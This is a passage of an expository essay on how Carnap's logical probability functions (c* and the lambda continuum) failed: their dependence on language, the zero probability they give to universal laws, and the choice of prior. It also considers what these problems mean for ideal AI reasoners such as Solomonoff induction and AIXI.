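# What the Failure of Carnap's Logical Probability Implies for Theories of Ideal AI Reasoners

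## Priors, logical probability and ideal reasoners

Inductive logic is the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis that it does not prove. A thousand green emeralds do not prove that the next emerald will be green, but most people would say that they make it likely. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) wanted to calculate the degree to which any evidence supports any hypothesis, using only logic and the meanings of words. According to *Inductive Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave most of his time to this project from 1942 until his death. He ended with a family of functions that give different numbers for the same evidence and hypothesis, and the numbers also depend on the language used to state the evidence. *Confirmation and Induction* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his attempt to derive probabilities from the form of sentences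 alone as a failure.

AI theorists have since built mathematical models of ideal reasoners. The best known are Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting how a sequence will continue, and AIXI, an agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. Like Carnap's functions, these models start from probabilities assigned before any evidence is considered. The objections to Carnap may therefore apply to them too, though not necessarily in the same form or with the same force.

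### What a reasoner has to start with

A reasoner who learns using probability needs a space of hypotheses, a prior and a rule for updating. The space contains the possibilities that the reasoner can tell apart, and a possibility missing from it can never gain support. The prior is the probability distribution the reasoner holds over that space before any evidence comes in. It has to obey the usual axioms: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

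The standard updating rule is conditionalization. When the reasoner learns E and nothing else, the new probability of each hypothesis H is its old probability given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than zero.

By Bayes's theorem, the posterior P(H | E) equals P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H) is the prior. The hypothesis itself often fixes P(E | H), but nothing comparable fixes P(H). For example, if a coin is fair, the probability of five heads in a row is 1/32, but this doesn't tell us how probable it was, before the tosses, that the coin is fair.

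Two people can correctly apply conditionalization, the rule that turns a prior into a posterior, to the same evidence and still disagree because their priors differ. Suppose Anna and Ben watch a coin land heads five times, and both allow only two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it has two heads. Anna starts by giving the two-headed hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and ends at 32/33, or about 0.97. Ben starts at 1/100 and ends at about 0.24. Conditionalization works on any prior that obeys the probability axioms, including a perverse one on which every head makes tails more likely next time.

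Taking their priors from earlier experience with coins doesn't help Anna and Ben either, because that experience would support one prior over another only given a still earlier prior. David Hume made the underlying point in 1739, when he argued that past observations alone give no reason for a conclusion about unobserved cases. In a probabilistic model, the prior supplies the additional assumption that such a conclusion needs.

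### Probability as a logical relation

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) held that logic supplies what is missing. He treated probability as a relation between two sets of propositions, the premises h and the conclusion a, and wrote a/h for its degree. Calling a conclusion probable without naming any evidence is like calling a town three miles distant without saying from where. Once the evidence is given, the degree of probability is not "subject to human caprice". Someone who says that Darwin had good grounds for the theory of natural selection is claiming that the evidence supports the theory, not just reporting a psychological inclination to agree with him. Keynes took this support to be weaker than the link between the premises and the conclusion of a syllogism, but just as objective.

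On this view, new evidence introduces a different relation, between the conclusion and the enlarged set of premises, without refuting the old probability. Keynes thought that the relation could not be defined in simpler terms and that people recognise it by reflection. He also thought that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that some cannot even be ranked against each other.

Like Keynes, the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson treated probability claims as statements of a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. *Johnson, William Ernest* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008) describes him as one of the first to do so. Keynes acknowledged Johnson's influence in the preface to the *Treatise*, but its extent is hard to establish because Johnson never finished his book on probability, and *Mind* printed the opening chapters only after his death. *W.E. Johnson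 and Cambridge thought on probability* (Aldrich, 2022) calls both the man and his influence elusive. In 1924 Johnson proposed that swapping individuals should leave probabilities unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap read the passage and took notes on it, then forgot it, and made the same condition central to his own theory in the 1940s.

The most damaging early criticism came from Frank Ramsey. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he said that he did not perceive the probability relations Keynes described, and he suspected that other people did not either, since they agreed so little about which relation held in a given case. If logic settles such matters, the degree of probability that "this is red" confers on "that is red" should be obvious in a case this simple, just as it is obvious that "this is red and round" entails "this is red", but nobody claims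 to know the number. Ramsey also doubted that every pair of propositions stands in a probability relation. He could find no connection between "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general" for a probability to measure, whereas Keynes would have said that there was a probability without a number.

Ramsey's simple examples rule out the most natural explanation for disagreement about logical probability relations, that the relations are real but hard to perceive in complicated cases. The disagreement does not by itself show that the relations don't exist. But after Ramsey, defenders of logical probability had to replace perception with an explicit definition from which the probability could be calculated. Carnap tried to do this for sentences as simple as Ramsey's.

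### The principle of indifference

An old rule, which Keynes named the principle of indifference, seems to give at least some of the probabilities. Under this rule, alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to prefer one to another.

Suppose a box holds one ball, and we know only that it is red, blue or yellow. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, we have no reason to prefer either, so red gets a probability of 1/2. If we divide them into red, blue and yellow, we have no reason to prefer any of the three, so red gets 1/3. The same ignorance has produced two different probabilities for the same claim. Keynes made the problem more vivid with the example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. Dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. These three colours exclude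 one another, so their total probability should be at most 1, but it is 3/2.

The obvious repair is to count only the most specific alternatives. In Keynes's careful version, the principle does not apply if either alternative divides into further possible alternatives of the same form. "Not red" divides into "blue" and "yellow", so the first calculation was invalid and red gets 1/3.

This works for the ball as long as everyone agrees on the list of colours. But Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, so someone who counts colours in Russian has four alternatives and gives red a probability of 1/4, even though the ball and what is known about it are the same.

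Dividing colours into ever finer shades does not solve the problem, because the spectrum has no smallest division, as Norton points out in *Problems for Probability*. One would have to spread probability evenly over some scale instead. Visible light runs from about 400 to 700 nanometres, so an even spread over wavelengths gives the band from 400 to 500 nanometres a probability of 1/3. Physicists can equally well describe the same light by its frequency, which runs from about 430 to 750 terahertz. The band then covers 600 to 750 terahertz, and an even spread over frequencies gives it a probability of about 0.47. Keynes illustrated this kind of case with the volume and density of a substance, and he accepted that his repaired principle gives no answer where there are no indivisible alternatives.

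Even where it does give an answer, the answer can be useless for learning. Keynes considered an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Should one treat every proportion as equally likely, or every "constitution", meaning every way of saying which particular balls are black? He ruled that only the constitutions qualify, because a proportion such as one half can come about in several ways. With four balls there are 16 constitutions, each with probability 1/16. Now suppose that the first three balls turn out to be black. Two constitutions remain, one with the fourth ball black and one with it white, and they are still equally probable. The chance that the fourth ball is black is 1/2, exactly what it was before anyone looked. A reasoner with this prior never learns anything about unseen balls from seen ones, however many there are. (Carnap's function c* goes the other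 way and starts from the proportions.)

Carnap rejected the principle in its unrestricted form. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "since this principle leads to contradictions, we have to give it up". He kept a narrower version, which first fixes a language, with its names and basic predicates, and then requires equal treatment of the individuals that the language names. The ball and the book therefore do not refute Carnap, but they do show how much a theory like his depends on the choice of language.

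Norton draws the more radical lesson that the contradictions come from assuming that a probability must represent ignorance. He sees no harm in saying that someone with no reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it. He would give every claim that logic leaves open a single value of ignorance, I, so that "red", "blue" and "red or blue" all receive I. This removes the contradiction but breaks the addition rule, since I + I equals I only if I is zero. A model of learning by conditionalization cannot use such a value, because it must start with a probability distribution.

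### Coherence and nothing more

Ramsey proposed to stop looking for the right prior. He treated a probability as a person's degree of belief and measured it by the bets the person would accept. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view independently a few years later, and the American statistician Leonard Savage turned it into a full theory of rational choice in 1954. On this subjective view, a rational person's prior only has to be coherent, which means that it obeys the axioms of probability.

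The usual argument for coherence is that degrees of belief that obey the probability axioms never expose their owner to a guaranteed loss on bets. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not, and so regards 60 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the belief is true. A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for £1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so the buyer loses 20 pence whatever the weather. But a great many priors obey the axioms, including Anna's, Ben's and the perverse one on which heads makes tails more likely.

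*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the resulting position as the establishment view among Bayesians, who treat learning as the updating of probabilities. On this view, rational people have coherent beliefs and update them by conditionalization, and their priors express assumptions about the world that have no ultimate justification. Not every Bayesian accepts all of this. The philosopher Colin Howson, for example, did not regard conditionalization as a core principle. Still, the view has largely displaced logical probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, today's most popular theory of confirmation is to a great extent what remains of Carnap's after philosophers replaced logical probability with degrees of belief.

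The two camps disagree about people whose priors are coherent but bizarre. Keynes would say that someone who sees a thousand green emeralds and confidently expects the next one to be blue has misjudged the evidence, whereas a strict subjectivist can say only that this person started from different assumptions. Subjectivists reply that such differences tend to shrink as evidence accumulates. After 20 heads in a row, Ben's probability for the two-headed coin is above 0.9999, practically the same as Anna's. This reply works well for people who take the same hypotheses seriously, although it sets no general limit on how long agreement will take. It fails for anyone who gave the two-headed coin a prior of zero, because conditionalization never raises a probability of zero.

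Part of the dispute also comes from confusing two questions. In his late work, Carnap distinguished credence from credibility. Credence is a particular person's degree of belief at a particular time, while credibility is the starting function from which a rational person's credences would arise as evidence came in. He agreed with de Finetti and Savage that a person's credences can be rational without treating all individuals alike, and he required equal treatment only of credibility. Ideal reasoners in AI theory have a starting function in this sense, so Carnap's question applies to them too.

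AI theorists have their own reasons for wanting a prior that is not arbitrary. They offer an ideal reasoner as a standard for real systems, and if the prior is a matter of taste, almost any sequence of predictions is ideal under some prior, so the standard excludes very little. The other reason is practical. Every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions built into it that help in some circumstances and do harm in others, which Sterkenburg notes is a basic lesson of machine learning. A prior that did well in all circumstances would spare designers from guessing what the world is like. The best-known candidate is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior of 1964, which gives higher probability to data that short computer programs can produce. Researchers have recently returned to it to try to understand deep learning.

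A prior that looks objective may still depend on somebody's choice of terms, and two tests help to expose such a choice. The first is to restate the same facts with different primitive terms and check whether the probabilities stay the same. The second uses a predicate like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which is true of green things examined before a set time and of blue things not examined before then. The test is whether the theory itself gives any reason to expect that emeralds examined later will be green and not grue.

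## Carnap's confirmation function c*

Carnap published the definition of c* in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) and included it in an appendix to *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The function assigns a number, c*(h, e), to the support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h. Carnap thought of this support as partial logical implication. If e implies h, then h is true in every possible case in which e is true. If the degree of confirmation is 3/4, then h is true in three quarters of those cases. This fraction depends on how much weight each possible case has, and the definition of c* is mainly a way of assigning those weights.

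### Four balls and one predicate

Suppose an urn holds four balls, named a, b, c and d, and our language has a single predicate, B, meaning "is black". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Carnap's construction with a language of this size. A state-description specifies whether each ball is black, so there are 2⁴ = 16 state-descriptions. These are the 16 cases that Keynes called constitutions.

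Carnap first gives the state-descriptions positive weights that add up to 1. The weight m of any other sentence is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it is true, and c(h, e) is the usual conditional probability, m(h and e) / m(e).

Every choice of weights yields a function that obeys the probability axioms. Carnap thought that Keynes and most other modern authors had gone no further than these axioms. Their theorems let us calculate new probabilities from old ones, but they don't supply any probabilities to start from, except in some cases where the value is 0 or 1.

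Carnap then requires exchangeability, which Johnson had proposed and Carnap called symmetry. If swapping names turns one state-description into another, the two must have the same weight. For example, "a, b and c are black and d is not" must have the same weight as "a, b and d are black and c is not". His reason was that deductive logic also treats individuals alike, since a valid argument about a and b remains valid if c and d replace them. He added that writers on probability had always assumed symmetry without saying so, because they ask how many observed things had a property and never which ones. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), Carnap regarded such conditions as requirements of rationality, especially in his early work.

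The 16 state-descriptions fall into five groups according to how many balls are black. Each group corresponds to a structure-description, such as "three balls are black and one is not". Exchangeability requires the state-descriptions within a group to have equal weight, but it doesn't determine how the total weight is divided among the groups. Carnap gives each group 1/5 of the total.

| Black balls | State-descriptions | Weight of the group | Weight of each state-description |
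|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Suppose that a, b and c turn out to be black. Two state-descriptions fit this evidence. The one in which d is also black has weight 1/5, and the one in which d is not black has weight 1/20. The evidence therefore has weight 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4, and the probability that d is black is 1/5 divided by 1/4, which is 4/5. The same calculation gives 1/2 before any ball is drawn, 2/3 after one black ball and 3/4 after two.

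These numbers rise because c* favours uniform worlds before any evidence is considered. A state-description in which all the balls are alike has a probability of 1/5, while each of the six with two black balls has a probability of 1/30.

Giving all 16 state-descriptions the same weight would rule out learning, even though it might seem fairer. This is the prior from Keynes's urn. Carnap illustrated the problem with 101 individuals. Equal weights give the last one a probability of 1/2 of having a property, whether 100, 50 or none of the first hundred have it. To adopt equal weights, he wrote, would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Carnap thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had proposed this function in the *Tractatus* without working out its consequences.

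Carnap saw compelling reasons for exchangeability, but he did not claim that logic alone dictates equal weights for structure-descriptions. "All four are black" and "two are black and two are not" differ conspicuously in logical form, so he could not appeal to indifference between them. He wrote that only the consequences of c* could justify choosing it, and in 1950 he added that it might not be the best function possible. Justifying c* by its consequences is already a retreat from the idea that logic fixes the prior, since a person has to judge whether those consequences are sensible.

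### The general rule

With a second independent predicate, "heavy", the balls fall into four basic kinds: black and heavy, black and not heavy, heavy and not black, and neither. In general, p independent predicates produce k = 2^p basic kinds, which Carnap called Q-properties. A structure-description now gives the number of individuals of each kind. Carnap defined a property's width, w, as the number of basic kinds that make it up. With these two predicates, "black" has width 2 and "black and heavy" has width 1.

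The rule for predicting the next individual follows from counting. If n individuals include n₁ of the first kind, n₂ of the second and so on, there are (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!) structure-descriptions, which share the total weight equally. The one that fits these numbers covers n! / (n₁! n₂! … n_k!) state-descriptions. Each of them therefore has the weight

n₁! n₂! … n_k! (k − 1)! / (n + k − 1)!

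Now add one more individual, of kind i. The top of the fraction grows by a factor of nᵢ + 1 and the bottom by a factor of n + k, so the new individual is of kind i with probability (nᵢ + 1)/(n + k). (It makes no difference how many further individuals the language names, because c* gives a sentence about particular individuals the same weight in all these languages.) Adding up the w kinds that make up B gives

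P(next individual is B) = (n_B + w) / (n + k),

where n_B is the number of Bs among the n individuals observed. With one predicate, w is 1 and k is 2, so three black balls out of three give 4/5, as before.

The result is a weighted average of w/k, the share of basic kinds that count as B, and n_B/n, the observed frequency of B. The language fixes w/k. The first fraction has weight k and the second has weight n, the number of observations, so the observed frequency dominates once n is much larger than k. Carnap later replaced the weight k with an adjustable parameter, lambda.

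Carnap regarded width as his main advance over the classical theory. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives (n_B + 1)/(n + 2) for any property, so every property starts at 1/2. This leads to the same contradiction as Keynes's book-cover example. Under c*, by contrast, with three independent predicates, "black, heavy and smooth" starts at 1/8 and "black, heavy or smooth" starts at 7/8.

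### What Carnap could derive

Carnap rested his case for c* on its consequences, so he worked out many of them. Some depend only on exchangeability. If 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are black, and we know nothing else, any particular ball is black with probability 0.3, whichever exchangeable function we use. Inferences from a sample to another sample, or to the whole population, depend on the choice of c* and on the widths of the properties.

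He also found a way to measure the strength of arguments from analogy. Suppose that b and c share a property of width w₁, and that b also has a more specific property of width w₂. Learning about b raises the probability that c has the more specific property from w₂/w₁ to (w₂ + 1)/(w₁ + 1). In the language with "black", "heavy" and "smooth", if both balls are black and b is also heavy, the probability that c is heavy rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If both are black and heavy, and b is also smooth, the probability that c is smooth rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A closer resemblance therefore gives more support, but a single analogy never gives very much, and Carnap thought that this was right. The logician Janina Hosiasson had tried to prove from her own axioms that analogy raises probability at all, but had not found a proof.

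Carnap's most impressive result concerns the variety of evidence. Scientists testing whether all metals expand when heated will try several metals, not just iron. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had doubted that a single number could reflect both the number and the variety of tests. One of Nagel's examples compares 100 successful tests, 50 on each of two kinds of specimen, with 200 successful tests split 198 to 2. Carnap calculated that, under plausible assumptions, the smaller but balanced set confirms the law more than four times as strongly.

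This follows from Bayes's theorem. When a law implies the test results, its new probability is its old one divided by the probability those results had beforehand. If "expands" and "does not expand" have equal widths of 1 within each kind of metal, c* gives 50 successes in a row on one metal a probability of 1/51. The balanced set therefore multiplies the law's probability by 51 × 51 = 2,601, while the lopsided set multiplies it by only 199 × 3 = 597. After a hundred successes with iron, another is already very probable, so it adds little to the law's probability.

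These results match a fair amount of ordinary scientific judgment. But exchangeability also makes the rule ignore the order of the draws. If the balls come out alternately black and not black, then after six draws the rule gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 1/2 that the next ball is black, and it gives the same value after any even number of draws. Carnap later said that exchangeability applies only where names have the same logical nature, which excludes names that mark positions in a series. Hilary Putnam's 1963 objection to Carnap depends on patterns in such a series.

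### Changing the language

We can test c* by restating the same facts in another language. Three balls have been drawn, and all are black. Someone adds the predicate "heavy" to the language, but nobody weighs a ball. There are now four basic kinds, two of which are black, so the probability that the next ball is black falls from 4/5 to (3 + 2)/(3 + 4) = 5/7. Adding "smooth" as well lowers it to (3 + 4)/(3 + 8) = 7/11.

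| Predicates added to "black" | Basic kinds | Probability that the fourth ball is black | Black balls in a row needed to reach 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 | 12 |
| 5 | 64 | 35/67 ≈ 0.52 | 96 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,027/2,051 ≈ 0.50 | 3,072 |

As predicates are added to the language, the value tends to 1/2, which is what equal weights on state-descriptions would give. The evidence about colour stays the same, but the number of structure-descriptions grows. For four balls, there are 5 structure-descriptions with one predicate and 35 with two. All four balls are black in five of the 35, so the prior probability of that outcome falls from 1/5 to 1/7.

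In any of these languages, observing enough black balls brings the probability as close to 1 as we like. But each added predicate doubles the number of black balls needed to reach 4/5, and for any fixed amount of evidence, the probability barely moves from its initial value if the language is rich enough.

Some changes of vocabulary leave c* unchanged. Suppose we keep "black" but replace "heavy" with "matched", which is true of balls that are both black and heavy and of balls that are neither. "Black" and "matched" divide the balls into the same four basic kinds as "black" and "heavy", so every value of c* stays the same. For languages with the same names, c* therefore depends on the finest division into kinds, not on the words used to describe it.

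Wesley Salmon argued in the early 1960s that functions such as c* must be rejected because they give incompatible values for the same sentences. Carnap had already written in 1950 that degree of confirmation is relative to the language system as well as to the evidence. That removes the formal contradiction, but it doesn't help someone who has to act. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if the next ball is black costs 75 pence. It is worth buying if the probability is 4/5 but not if it is 5/7, and the buyer can't tell from the balls drawn so far which language to use.

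*Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic* (Kaneko, 2012) connects this problem with Carnap's break from Wittgenstein. For Wittgenstein, elementary sentences pictured the world completely, so there was only one correct set of possible worlds. Carnap's simplest sentences belong to an artificial language, so his possible cases depend on how people design that language.

In 1950 Carnap did say which language to use, setting two requirements that French (2015) describes in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*. The basic predicates had to be independent, so that no simple sentence follows from others or conflicts with them. This excludes having both "black" and "white" as basic predicates. The predicates also had to be complete, which means that they express every qualitative respect in which observation could show individuals to differ. The universe must be "neither richer nor poorer in qualitative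 attributes" than the language indicates. If balls differ in weight, the language that contains only "black" fails the completeness requirement, so 4/5 was not the right answer.

Keith Lehrer used the same idea against Salmon in *Descriptive completeness and inductive methods* (1964). He argued that c* gives incompatible values in two languages only if at least one of them is not complete enough, and proposed a rule that always selects a more complete language. In *Descriptive Completeness and Linguistic Variance* (1967), Michalos called Lehrer's defence of the rule unacceptable, but was also unconvinced by Salmon's reply to this kind of proposal.

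To know that a list of predicates meets the completeness requirement, we would have to know every respect in which things differ, and we find that out by investigating the world. If physicists discovered that some balls are magnetic, we would have to lower the probability that the next ball is black, although nobody had learned anything about colour. If we always switch to the more complete language, every such prediction moves towards 1/2 for as long as people keep finding new attributes. The two requirements also don't determine which attributes are basic. A list could satisfy both and still include Goodman's "grue", unless something else fixes what counts as a qualitative attribute.

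Carnap himself relaxed both requirements in the early 1950s, and French notes that he later admitted to having always felt uneasy about completeness. According to the textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, Carnap later required that adding new families of predicates leave existing degrees of confirmation unchanged. The function c* violates this condition.

### Laws with probability zero

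The other well-known defect of c* appears even if everyone agrees on the language. Go back to the single predicate "black" and consider the law that all balls are black. If there are N balls, this is one of N + 1 structure-descriptions, so its prior probability is 1/(N + 1). The prediction rule gives the same result, because the probability that the first n balls are all black is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

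After n black balls, the law that all N balls are black has probability (n + 1)/(N + 1). With a thousand black balls observed out of a million, that is about 0.001, even though the next ball is black with probability 1,001/1,002. If the number of balls is infinite, the law has probability zero however many black balls are observed, and the claim that there is an exception somewhere has probability 1 from the beginning. In a finite universe, laws that exclude more basic kinds have even lower probabilities. When n and N are large, a law that excludes w kinds has a probability of roughly (n/N)^w, so with the same thousand out of a million, a law that excludes three kinds has a probability of about one in a billion.

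Carnap accepted the result but denied that it mattered much. He argued that an engineer who calls a law of mechanics very reliable means that this bridge will not be an exception, or perhaps that no bridge built in the next thousand years will be. The engineer isn't claiming that the law has no exception anywhere in space and time. Carnap therefore proposed to measure a law's reliability by its instance confirmation, the probability that a new individual will conform to it. A variant for laws such as "all swans are white" is the probability that the next swan will be white. If "white swan" and "non-white swan" each have width 1, then observing 98 white swans and no non-white ones gives a probability of 99/100. This value does not depend on the size of the universe, so it stays high even in an infinite one.

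Carnap concluded that predictions do not need laws. We can reason directly from the swans we have seen to the next one, and laws are just convenient tools for finding such predictions.

This is quite a convincing account of the engineer, but not of what it means to confirm a law, because instance confirmation can be high for a law that we know to be false. After 999 white swans and one black one, the probability that the next swan is white is 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998, which is higher than for the law that had 98 instances and no exceptions. Carnap's theorem implies that if the number of counterexamples stays fixed as the sample grows, instance confirmation approaches 1. Instance confirmation measures how often a law will fail, but a physicist may also want to know whether the law is true.

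The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka changed the prior instead, in *A two-dimensional continuum of inductive methods* (1966). His approach begins by asking which basic kinds exist at all, and only then asks how common they are. Suppose there are infinitely many balls. Either all are black, or none are, or there are some of each. As a simple illustration, give each of these possibilities a probability of 1/3, and use c* to make predictions in the mixed case. A run of n black balls is certain if all are black, impossible if none are, and has probability 1/(n + 1) in the mixed case. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that all balls are black becomes

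(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

That is 4/5 after three black balls and 101/102 after a hundred. A single non-black ball reduces it to zero, as it should.

The change requires giving up what *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996) calls Johnson's sufficientness postulate, on which c* and its later relatives rest. Under this postulate, the probability that the next individual is of a given kind depends only on how many individuals we have seen and how many of them were of that kind. In Hintikka's systems, it also depends on how many different kinds we have seen.

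Giving laws a nonzero initial probability requires another free choice. Logic does not require "all are black" to start at 1/3. If it starts at 1/100, and the mixed case at 98/100, it takes 97 black balls in a row to raise the law's probability to 1/2. In addition to Carnap's lambda, Hintikka's systems have a parameter, alpha, that controls the initial probabilities of laws. As alpha grows without limit, these probabilities return to zero.

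Even after this repair, the probabilities depend on the language. If we add "heavy" to "black", there are four basic kinds of ball and 15 possibilities for which kinds exist. All the balls are black in three of these, so giving the possibilities equal probability gives the law an initial probability of 1/5 instead of 1/3. Adding "smooth" as well lowers it to 1/17.

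## Carnap's continuum of inductive methods and his last system

In the predictions of c*, the starting value fixed by the language has a weight of k, the number of basic kinds. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap replaced this weight with a parameter, λ (lambda), which can be any positive number. If n_j of the n individuals observed are of kind j, then

P(next individual is of kind j) = (n_j + λ/k) / (n + λ).

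Someone who follows this rule predicts as if they had seen λ individuals, spread evenly over the k kinds, before the real observations began. The higher λ is, the more observations it takes to outweigh the prior. The table shows the probability that the next ball is black when every ball so far has been black and "black" is the only predicate, so that k = 2.

| λ | After 3 black balls | After 30 | After 300 |
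|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the straight rule) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 2 (c*) | 0.8 | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.875 | 0.984 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The straight rule, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended, takes the observed frequency as the probability. After one black ball, it assigns probability 1 to the next ball being black. Li's *How to confirm “all ravens are black”?* states the prior behind this rule, which gives probability 1/k to each world in which all individuals are alike and zero to every other world. An infinite λ gives equal weight to all state-descriptions, so a reasoner who uses it never learns. Carnap treated these two methods as limiting cases, and the function c* lies between them, at λ = k.

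### Johnson's condition

The formula may look like one choice among many, but two conditions are enough to produce it. One is exchangeability. The other is Johnson's sufficientness postulate, which Hintikka later gave up: the probability that the next individual is of kind j depends only on n_j and n. Li states the theorem for languages with at least two predicates, and therefore at least four basic kinds. A prior meets both conditions if and only if its predictions have the form

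(n_j + λγ_j) / (n + λ),

where γ_j is the probability of kind j before any observations. If we also require the prior to treat all kinds alike, every γ_j equals 1/k and we have Carnap's formula.

To see why the condition is so restrictive, suppose that balls are red, blue or yellow, and compare two samples of ten that differ only in that one has an extra red ball where the other has an extra blue one. Johnson's condition makes yellow equally probable after either sample, so any probability that red gains must come from blue. This has to hold whatever the numbers of red and blue balls are, which is possible only if, for a fixed sample size, the probability of each color rises linearly with its count. Exchangeability connects the lines for samples of different sizes, leaving only λ and the starting probabilities free. The argument fails with just two kinds, because n and n_j already determine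 how many individuals are of the other kind, and linearity then has to be assumed separately.

One further judgment fixes λ. Suppose there are four kinds, each with a starting probability of 1/4, and a reasoner would lower a kind's probability to 1/5 after seeing one individual of a different kind. Then λ is 4, and all the reasoner's other predictions follow.

Johnson's condition also excludes some sensible reasoning. Suppose that ball b is black, heavy and smooth, and that ball c is black but not heavy. Under Carnap's formula, the probability that c is smooth is 1/2 for every positive λ, as if b had never been observed, because b belongs to neither of the two kinds that c might belong to. Their shared colour makes no difference because they differ in weight. Most real analogies are between things known to differ in some way. Hesse argued in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* that the λ-system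 was too weak to handle analogical arguments, and that a successor system Carnap had announced could handle them.

Changing λ does not help with laws either. Li shows that for every λ above zero, a law such as "all ravens are black" has probability zero in an infinite universe. At λ = 0, observing one black raven makes it certain that all ravens are black.

### New predicates and finer divisions

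The continuum removes one of the two kinds of language dependence that affect c*. For a property made up of w basic kinds, λ/k in the formula becomes λw/k. Suppose λ = 2 and the three balls drawn so far are all black. In the language with only "black", w/k is 1/2 and the next ball is black with probability (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5. If we add "heavy", two of the four kinds are black, so w/k is still 1/2 and the probability is still 4/5. Further independent predicates make no difference. The predictions of c* fell towards 1/2 because its λ equals k, which doubles with each new predicate.

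Dividing a quality more finely still changes the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carnap's 1963 version, which groups predicates into families, such as the colours, so that each individual has exactly one predicate from each family. The number of predicates in the family then replaces k. Suppose the colours are red, blue and yellow, λ is 2, and three red balls have come out of the urn. The probability that the next ball is red is (3 + 2/3)/5, or about 0.73. Someone who counts light blue and dark blue as separate colours, as Russian speakers do, gets (3 + 2/4)/5 = 0.70.

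The gap shrinks as evidence accumulates and is less than a thousandth after 300 balls. But before any observations it is still the difference between 1/3 and 1/4, whatever positive value λ takes. We could keep red at 1/3 by giving each of the two blues a starting probability of 1/6, but we would then need a reason to treat the two blues together as equal to red, and counting predicates does not provide one.

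### No value of λ is best in every world

Carnap looked for a way to compare values of λ without relying on any of them. As French explains, he assumed a complete description of a world and calculated how accurate each method would be there. Imagine a very large urn in which a proportion r of the balls are black. A reasoner draws n balls and uses the λ-formula to estimate r. Averaged over all possible samples, the squared error of the estimate is

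(n r(1 − r) + λ²(1/2 − r)²) / (n + λ)².

The part with r(1 − r) comes from the luck of the draw, and a larger λ reduces its effect. The part with λ² comes from the pull of the prior towards 1/2, which does harm when r is far from 1/2. These are the errors for samples of ten balls:

| Share of black balls | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 5.25 | λ = 10 | λ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
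| 30% | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0 |

The best value is λ = r(1 − r)/(r − 1/2)². It is zero if all the balls are alike, 5.25 if 30% are black, and infinite if the urn is evenly mixed. Choosing λ therefore amounts to guessing how uniform the world is. We would have to know r to calculate the best value, but r is what we are trying to estimate.

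Carnap did prove one general result, that in any universe with at least two unlike individuals, some positive λ has a smaller average error than the straight rule (λ = 0). Many statisticians preferred unbiased estimates, which are correct on average over all samples, and in the λ-system only the straight rule gives them. The proof counts against λ = 0 in every universe that is not perfectly uniform, but it doesn't recommend any particular positive value for all of them. For an urn of a thousand balls with a single odd one, the best λ is only about 0.004.

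In 1952 Carnap compared inductive methods to tools, writing that a person may change methods "just as he changes a saw or an automobile", and for similar reasons. They might consider how often a method's predictions have come true, how easy the calculations are, and even how elegant the rules are. For Carnap, adopting a value of λ was a practical decision, which could be more or less suitable for a purpose but not true or false.

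One weakness of the comparison is that we need induction to conclude that a saw that has cut well will probably go on cutting well, just as we do to conclude that a successful value of λ will go on doing well. Someone who changes λ in the light of results has also stopped updating by conditionalization. They could keep conditionalizing by spreading their initial probability over several values of λ, but this requires a prior over λ, and the resulting mixture generally violates Johnson's condition. Carnap later retreated, and by 1963, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded choosing a method by its results as inferior to choosing it on principle, after settling on a theoretical framework.

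### The Basic System

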